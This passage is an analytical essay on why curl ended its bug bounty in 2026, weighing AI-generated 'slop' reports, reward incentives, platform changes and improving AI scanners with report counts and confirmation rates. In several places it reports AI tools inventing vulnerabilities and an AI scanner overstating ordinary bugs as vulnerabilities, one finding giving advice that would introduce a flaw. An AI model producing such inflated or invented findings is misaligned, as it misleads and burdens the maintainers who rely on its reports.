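The slop that Stenberg could recognize doesn't account for a drop of that size. If curl kept getting its usual mix of reports, 15% of them real, and added slop made up a fifth of the new total, as he estimated in mid-2025, the confirmed rate would fall only to 12%. Slop would have to make up two thirds of all reports for the rate to fall to 5%.

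That is possible. In his FOSDEM slides a few days later, Stenberg estimated that 30–70% of submissions were slop, but added that the exact rate was hard to assess. He had labeled far fewer, marking 35 of the 181 reports in 2025 as likely slop. A reader of the December chart, writing as Clemens, pointed out that the trend stayed the same without those 35, and asked whether the count was too low or something else was going on. The remaining 146 reports were still 70% more than the total for 2024.

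His second reason, worse reports from humans, is meant to cover this remainder. Yet in the same post he presumed that these reporters "too were actually misled by AI", with the fact better hidden. If so, his first two reasons are the same; otherwise, something else made people send worse reports in 2025, and he doesn't suggest what. His published counts don't show which is true. Until August, about two thirds of reports showed neither a vulnerability nor a bug, the same share as before chatbots, so any rise in that share must have come in the last five months of the year, for which he gave no full breakdown.

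That winter, many reporters claimed that curl allowed "CRLF injection". CR and LF are the two characters that end a line in many internet protocols, and somebody who can slip them into a request may be able to add lines that the program's author never intended. In these reports, the characters came only from the user running curl or the program using its library. Stenberg said that no actual user had ever complained about this, and the project added a note to its documentation explaining that curl mostly doesn't try to prevent it. A chatbot could easily produce such a claim, but so could a person who had read about injection flaws and not considered who was adding the characters.

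### Poking holes

Stenberg's third reason was the reporters' attitude. He had "started to get the feeling" that many of them twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and argued for it at length, but would not write a fix or work with the team to improve curl. He did not say how many did this, and reporters had been overrating their findings for years.

Reward money nevertheless best explains the complaint that reporters argue over severity, which they can do without AI. The bounty paid many times more for a critical flaw than for a low-severity one and nothing extra for a patch, so a reporter could gain far more by winning an argument about severity than by writing a fix. Ending the rewards removes this reason to argue, but a smaller one remains, since a published CVE names the person who found the flaw, and a severe one looks better on a résumé.

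Stenberg was less consistent about the reporters' motives. In the announcement he wrote of "bad faith" and "made up lies", and he had begun to call the practice "terror reporting". Ten days earlier he had described the same sort of people as misled, and in his FOSDEM slides he listed both money and sincere belief as causes. Presumably some reporters were acting in bad faith and others were misled.

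### Had researchers already found the easy flaws?

Stenberg also wondered whether researchers had already picked the "low hanging fruit" in the bounty's first five years. If so, the confirmed rate would fall even without slop, because fewer flaws would be left to find.

His running totals allow a rough test. By the end of 2024 the bounty had produced 76 confirmed vulnerabilities, 12 of them from that year's 86 reports. It closed with 87. The other 11 therefore came from the 181 reports of 2025 and at least 20 in January 2026:

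| | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | 12 | 14% |
| 2025 and the first weeks of 2026 | at least 201 | 11 | about 5% |

(The second rate comes out slightly above the "below 5%" in the announcement. At FOSDEM, Brockmeier heard Stenberg say one in 20 or 30, which is gloomier than the totals, at about one in 18.)

The number of reports more than doubled, while the number of real vulnerabilities hardly changed, at about a dozen a year. The share of good reports therefore seems to have fallen because there were more bad ones. If curl had run out of easy flaws, the number of good reports should have fallen too. The numbers are small, and good reports did become rarer in the first half of 2025, when the team confirmed only five in seven months. But between mid-December and 2 January, the list of vulnerabilities waiting for publication grew from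 three to six, all of low or medium severity, compared with nine published in the whole of 2025.

People using the old methods may have found most of the flaws those methods could find, while AI-powered analyzers made it possible to find more, including the three vulnerabilities pending in mid-December. Later figures fit this explanation better than the idea that curl had few flaws left. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15–16%, and that more reports were coming in than ever.

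### Other projects paid too

HackerOne gave Stenberg a chart comparing curl with other open-source projects on its platform over the previous four quarters. curl's line rose sharply. The lines for other projects that also paid bounties, such as the programming language Ruby, the web framework Rails and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, stayed mostly flat or declined slightly.

Stenberg published the chart under the heading "Other projects do better" and wrote that he suspected money was "a big part of the explanation". But a reward alone does not seem enough to cause a flood of reports, because Ruby and Rails also offered rewards and the chart shows no flood for either.

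Curl had not raised its rewards in 2025 either, but AI had made reports much quicker to write. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 500 USD is worth 5 USD on average, which nobody would spend two days on, but it may be worth ten minutes with a chatbot. On this account, the reward had always given people a reason to gamble on weak reports, and AI cut the time each attempt took. That explains how a constant reward could lead to a sudden rise in reports, but not why curl's experience differed from that of Ruby and Rails, whose reporters had the same chatbots. Something about curl must have drawn people there first, perhaps its fame, or the ease with which a chatbot can invent a memory error in a C program. Stenberg left the exact reason to "further speculation and research".

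Node.js may not belong in the quiet group, though. Five days before Stenberg's post, Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announced that low-quality reports had been increasing for years and, over the holidays, had exceeded what the team could handle. The project had received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js’ New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* puts the usual number at six or seven a month. The OpenJS Foundation's *openjs security update q1 26* (2026) calls all of the 30-odd reports invalid. If HackerOne's chart stopped at the end of December, it covered only the first half of this period.

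Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, also received a surge of reports that winter. Its bounty program is on YesWeHack, a competitor of HackerOne, and offers up to 10,000 euros for a critical flaw, although the largest reward listed in YesWeHack's *Apache Log4j* is 1,750 euros. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, one of its maintainers, ppkarwasz (2026), counted 32 reports in the seventeen months from July 2024 to November 2025, then 17 in December and 20 in January. Perhaps one in twenty of these 69 reports described a real problem, even a minor one. He too called the surge a denial of service.

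These dates suggest that curl's problem with AI-generated reports was early more than it was unusual. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) places January 2026 in the "human-only submission era" and dates the start of AI-driven volume to February. That is wrong for curl, whose list of AI slop reports went back to 2023, but it may be about right for HackerOne's average customer.

Curl, Node.js and Log4j all paid bounties and all had a flood of reports, which fits the theory that money attracts them. Testing the theory also requires projects that didn't pay. Brockmeier reports that an audience member at Stenberg's FOSDEM talk came from a project that had never offered a bounty and had seen security reports increase by 600%. Without the starting number, this could mean a rise from one report to seven or from fifty to 350, but it shows that a project can have the problem without offering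 money.

The better evidence for Stenberg's view comes from comparing channels within curl and within Log4j. He had heard of other projects getting slop as public bug reports and pull requests on GitHub, where nobody pays for them, but curl had "not (yet) seen this". Log4j received 50 security reports from December to February and only about 20 ordinary bug reports. In both projects, people favored the channel that offered a reward. But money isn't the only difference between the channels. A security report can also earn its sender a CVE, and it stays private while the team reads it, so a bad one is less embarrassing. Stenberg himself explained the difference for pull requests by the roughly 200 automatic checks curl runs on each one, which it must pass before anybody needs to look at it. No such checks exist for a claim that curl has a vulnerability.

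### The case against closing

Some users complained that curl was treating a symptom of AI slop rather than its cause, and giving up an important way to keep the program secure. Stenberg largely agreed, according to *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties* (Goodin, 2026). He replied that curl was a small project with few active maintainers and no power over "all these people and their slop machines", and that the team had to act for its "survival and intact mental health". When someone on Mastodon doubted that ending the bounty would stop the slop, he answered that nothing could stop it, but that removing a strong incentive might slow it down.

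This modest defense is fair, because a small open-source project can't fix chatbots or the way companies advertise them. But curl could have tried a narrower measure first. Michiel Prins of HackerOne thought such measures existed, and Node.js chose one that same month. It kept its program but began to require a Signal of at least 1.0. Signal is a HackerOne score based on how projects have judged a person's earlier reports. By 19 February, newcomers without a score could no longer report to Node.js through HackerOne and had to contact its security team on Slack. Stenberg wanted curl to remain open to everyone, so he preferred to end payments for all reporters rather than block new ones from using the form. He rejected charging a fee for similar reasons.

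AMR put more of the blame on the platforms. As long as they reward any valid report and ignore the burden of false ones, people who send dozens of guesses to many projects can gain from it. curl's decision did not change that, and anyone who stopped sending guesses to curl could move on to another program.

AMR worried mainly that skilled researchers would stop looking at curl because it no longer paid, and that its flaws would then "accumulate and lie in wait" for attackers, who don't need a bounty because they profit from the attack. Stenberg wrote in the announcement that he believed the best reporters would still come forward. He had been more candid in his email ten days earlier, where he wrote "We believe, hope really".

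Joshua Rogers, who had sent curl the long lists of AI-assisted findings, told Elektroniktidningen that he would have ended the bounty long ago. He argued that anyone able to find a critical vulnerability in curl does it for the fame, and that even 10,000 USD is not much to such a person. His own conduct supports this, since curl paid nothing for the ordinary bugs that made up nearly all of his lists. But he added that a reward worth a lunch in Sweden can be a lot of money in a poorer country. That difference may explain why some people kept sending guesses for a few hundred dollars, and it also means that the bounty supported capable researchers who could not afford to work for fame.

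In the second half of 2025, Google and Aisle reported several of the real vulnerabilities. Both had AI tools to promote and would benefit from the credit even without a reward. Independent researchers such as Harry Sintonen, its top earner, would lose more if the bounty ended.

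## What removing the reward did to the flow of reports

If Stenberg was right that people invented vulnerabilities because curl might pay for them, invented reports should have become rarer after the payments stopped on 31 January 2026. In the announcement, he acknowledged a "non-zero risk" that reports would keep coming at the same rate. In that case the team would take further steps, which he preferred not to plan in advance.

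On 4 February, four days after the reward ended, Stenberg posted on Mastodon that "turning off the bug-bounty may not make much difference", according to Brockmeier. That was too soon to judge, because at January's rate curl would have received only about five reports in those four days.

### February on GitHub

The number of reports then fell. In the *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that he could not yet tell whether this was "a temporary low" caused by leaving HackerOne. AI slop had already turned up in the new GitHub inbox, even though reporters had no reason to expect money there. In the *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026, he counted eight reports in a little less than a month on GitHub, one of them a real vulnerability. The rate was about two reports a week, down from almost nine a week in the first half of January.

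GitHub's reporting system suited the team badly. Stenberg had assumed it would be good enough for curl because so many projects use it. *curl security moves again* lists fifteen shortcomings. GitHub emailed the full text of every report to the team, which could leak a flaw before curl had fixed it. The team could not publish a rejected report and had no labels for marking and counting slop. Members could not discuss a report without the reporter reading along. Switching to email would have made it hard to track several cases at once.

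curl officially returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Stenberg noted that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially" since the bounty ended, but he did not give the missing money all the credit. The people who sent slop might simply not have found the new address yet, and he wondered whether going back would let them in again. Reports did arrive as soon as the HackerOne inbox reopened, and to Stenberg it felt as if they had been waiting for it. Since curl still paid nothing, the low number in February probably had more to do with GitHub than with the reward.

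### The reports return without the slop

In the *Daniel's week* of 13 March 2026, Stenberg thought it was far too early to draw conclusions and wrote only that slop "may" have become less frequent. No reporter had mentioned the missing reward, so he believed they had understood the new terms. In the *Daniel's week* of 20 March, he counted six reports and wrote that obvious slop was still rarer than before the bounty ended.

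By April 2026, Stenberg was sure that the reports had changed. On the 3rd, in a remark quoted by Willison (2026), he described a shift from an "AI slop tsunami" to a "plain security report tsunami" that took him hours every day. In the *Daniel's week* of 18 April, he put the rate at one report every 20 hours. Four days later, in *High-Quality Chaos*, he wrote that slop was no longer a problem. curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, almost all of them written with AI, and the team was confirming 15–16% as vulnerabilities. He dated the change to curl's return to HackerOne.

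The average for 2025 understates how many reports curl was receiving by the end of that year. One report every 20 hours is 8.4 a week, and curl received about eight a week in December, while the bounty was still running. Apart from the month on GitHub, the number of reports had not fallen, but their quality had improved. The team confirmed two of December's 31 reports, and at April's confirmation rate it would have confirmed about five.

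Many reports still described neither a vulnerability nor a bug, though hardly any of these were now made up. Stenberg (2026) later wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the year's reports had described ordinary bugs. If the confirmed rate stayed near 15%, roughly two in five reports were worthless, compared with two in three before. At just over seven reports a week, that is about three worthless ones, more than the 2.2 a week curl received in the summer of 2025.

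### Good reports take longer

By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his days on these reports, and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. Halfway to the next release, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities.

A good report takes more of the team's time than slop does, because a confirmed flaw needs a patch and an advisory. Stenberg estimated hours to days for each report in his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Several people often reported the same flaw because they had run the same tools, and few of them sent a fix. The reports also began to delay other work, which they had not visibly done in 2025. curl 8.21.0, released on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for one release, but Stenberg wrote that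 it had fewer new features than the team had wanted.

From 1 July until the morning of 3 August, the project accepted no vulnerability reports. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg told bug reporters that their findings would have to wait until August, including emergencies unless the reporter had a paid support contract. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he recalled that the maintainers felt relieved within days. One person tried to get around the closure by writing to his private address, and he ignored the email.

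The team expected a backlog when the form reopened. The first report arrived after 30 minutes, but Stenberg counted only seven that week (*Daniel's week*, 8 August 2026). Reports were still arriving slowly two weeks later (*Daniel's week*, 23 August 2026). By early September the queue was long again, and most of it came from Aisle, the company whose analyzer had found three of curl's flaws in late 2025 (*Daniel's week*, 5 September 2026). From the weekend of 17 October, Stenberg counted about ten reports a day for several days (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026).

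The team responded by giving up secrecy for most reports. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub and to use HackerOne only for high and critical ones. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) gave the "avalanche" of reports as the only reason and called the change part of a "survival strategy". Handling a report takes as much work in public as in private, but more people can share the work. However, attackers get more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

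The team had also discussed dismissing all low-severity flaws but decided against it because reporters can appeal to the CVE program, and someone else would then issue the CVE.

### What Stenberg now calls slop

People who object to AI kept advising Stenberg to ignore the slop, by which they meant anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejected this advice because ignoring a real vulnerability found by an AI would leave curl's users exposed. He also rejected the word "slop", which to him implies that something is wrong or misleading, because the reports curl now received were typically accurate, though far too long. He said curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all of which had involved AI to some extent.

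In early 2025, Stenberg knew of no valid report made with AI, so signs of a chatbot were a good reason to suspect a report. By October 2026 every report had those signs, and the only way to tell whether one was slop was to check its claim. The decline in slop is therefore harder to measure, because Stenberg decides what counts and may now consider a wordy, wrong report an honest mistake when he would have called it slop a year earlier. But the rate of confirmed reports, which doesn't depend on what he calls slop, also rose.

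Stenberg described slop as "practically gone" since the spring, but in the *Daniel's week* of 14 August 2026 he reported banning a researcher who seemed to have been grossly misled by his AI.

### Forty-five findings from one scanner

On 5 November 2026, curl received an automated email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities, which had nothing to do with a reward. They came from OSS Scanner, a service run by the AI company Anthropic that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Stenberg explained in the *Daniel's week* of 14 November that he thought joining the program could be useful because Anthropic had recently found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023.

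The curl team confirmed five of the 45 reports (11.1%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

The share of findings confirmed as vulnerabilities was below curl's average for 2026, partly because the team had become stricter about accepting low-severity vulnerabilities. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real defect, compared with a third of the reports curl received in the first seven months of 2025. Stenberg thought the findings were good but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. In January he had suspected that people who exaggerated their findings were acting in bad faith, but this exaggeration came from a program that could not earn a reward.

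### Reward, platform or tools?

curl ended the reward and left HackerOne on the same day, and within weeks the reporters' tools had improved as well. The drop in slop therefore can't be credited to the reward alone.

The move to GitHub may explain February's low numbers, but not why slop stayed rare after curl returned to HackerOne, where people had submitted so much of it before.

Better tools explain more of the improvement in reports than the end of the bounty does. Curl received many more reports of real flaws, and ending a payment gives nobody a new reason to look for them. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects had noticed the same trend, people from 27 projects said yes, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel. It is very unlikely that all of those projects had just ended a bounty. When a reader asked what had changed in March to improve the reports so suddenly,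 Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Better tools could also have reduced the slop without changing anyone's motives. Someone who asks a chatbot for flaws in curl and forwards the answers will send less slop and more useful reports if the chatbot gets better at finding real flaws. The reporters' habits fit this explanation. The main difference in 2026 was that their claims were usually true. They still wrote reports that were much too long, still presented ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities and still rarely included a fix, all of which Stenberg had complained about while the bounty was running.

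Still, curl was flooded with bad reports in December 2025, even though good analyzers had been available since that autumn. Slop seemed to be getting rarer by mid-March, only six weeks after the payments stopped. Some people who had been guessing for money may have given up, and others with better tools may have taken their place. Reporters rarely mention which model they used, so it's hard to tell whether the people who once sent slop left or got better answers from their models.

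At FOSDEM on 1 February, an audience member asked Stenberg what to do about a 600% rise in security reports to a project that had never paid a bounty. He replied that there were many ways to limit reports, but that all of them make reporting harder. Good reports had not yet replaced the slop at curl, and the questioner's apparently sarcastic phrase "these wonderful security reports" suggests that most of the project's reports were bad. The project had no bounty to end, and whatever caused the rise in its reports may also have caused some of curl's slop.

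In hindsight, the contrast between curl's paid channel and its public bug tracker also looks like weaker evidence that money drew the reports. In his October slides, eight months after the last reward, Stenberg still described the flood as limited to vulnerability reports. Something other than money must attract people to that channel, and credit for a CVE is the obvious candidate. One reporter took curl's refusal to issue a CVE to MITRE, the organization that settles such disputes, and lost in June. A commenter on Brockmeier's article, willy, similarly argued that open-source contributions in general are worth far more to a student who wants a well-paid programming job than the price of the AI.

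The number of reports also varied enormously while the reward stayed at zero:

| Period | Reward | Main channel | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks to 27 December 2025 | yes | HackerOne | about 8 a week | 2 of 31 |
| February 2026 | no | GitHub | about 2 a week | 1 of 8 |
| Mid-April | no | HackerOne | about 8 a week | 15–16% |
| First week of August | no | HackerOne | 7 | 1 |
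| Several days from 17 October | no | HackerOne | about 10 a day | not given |
| Week to 21 November | no | GitHub | 8 | 0 |

The last row comes from the *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026. A single company can cause a swing of this size, as Aisle did in September.

AMR's fear that curl would lose its supply of real findings did not come true. In the *Daniel's week* of 18 September 2026, Stenberg counted 45 vulnerabilities published since January. The next release added 24, according to the 16 October edition, and in the 5 December edition he had 19 more ready for the release on 9 December. Those would bring the year's total to 88, one more than the bounty produced in almost seven years, although a few of the 88 date from the bounty's final weeks.

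The bounty might not have survived 2026 anyway. The lowest reward was roughly 500 USD, for a low-severity flaw, so 88 rewards would have cost at least 44,000 USD. The bounty had paid out a little over 100,000 USD in its whole lifetime. Stenberg suggested in his *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026 that the growing number of good reports had also contributed to the pause at the Internet Bug Bounty, which used to pay curl's rewards.
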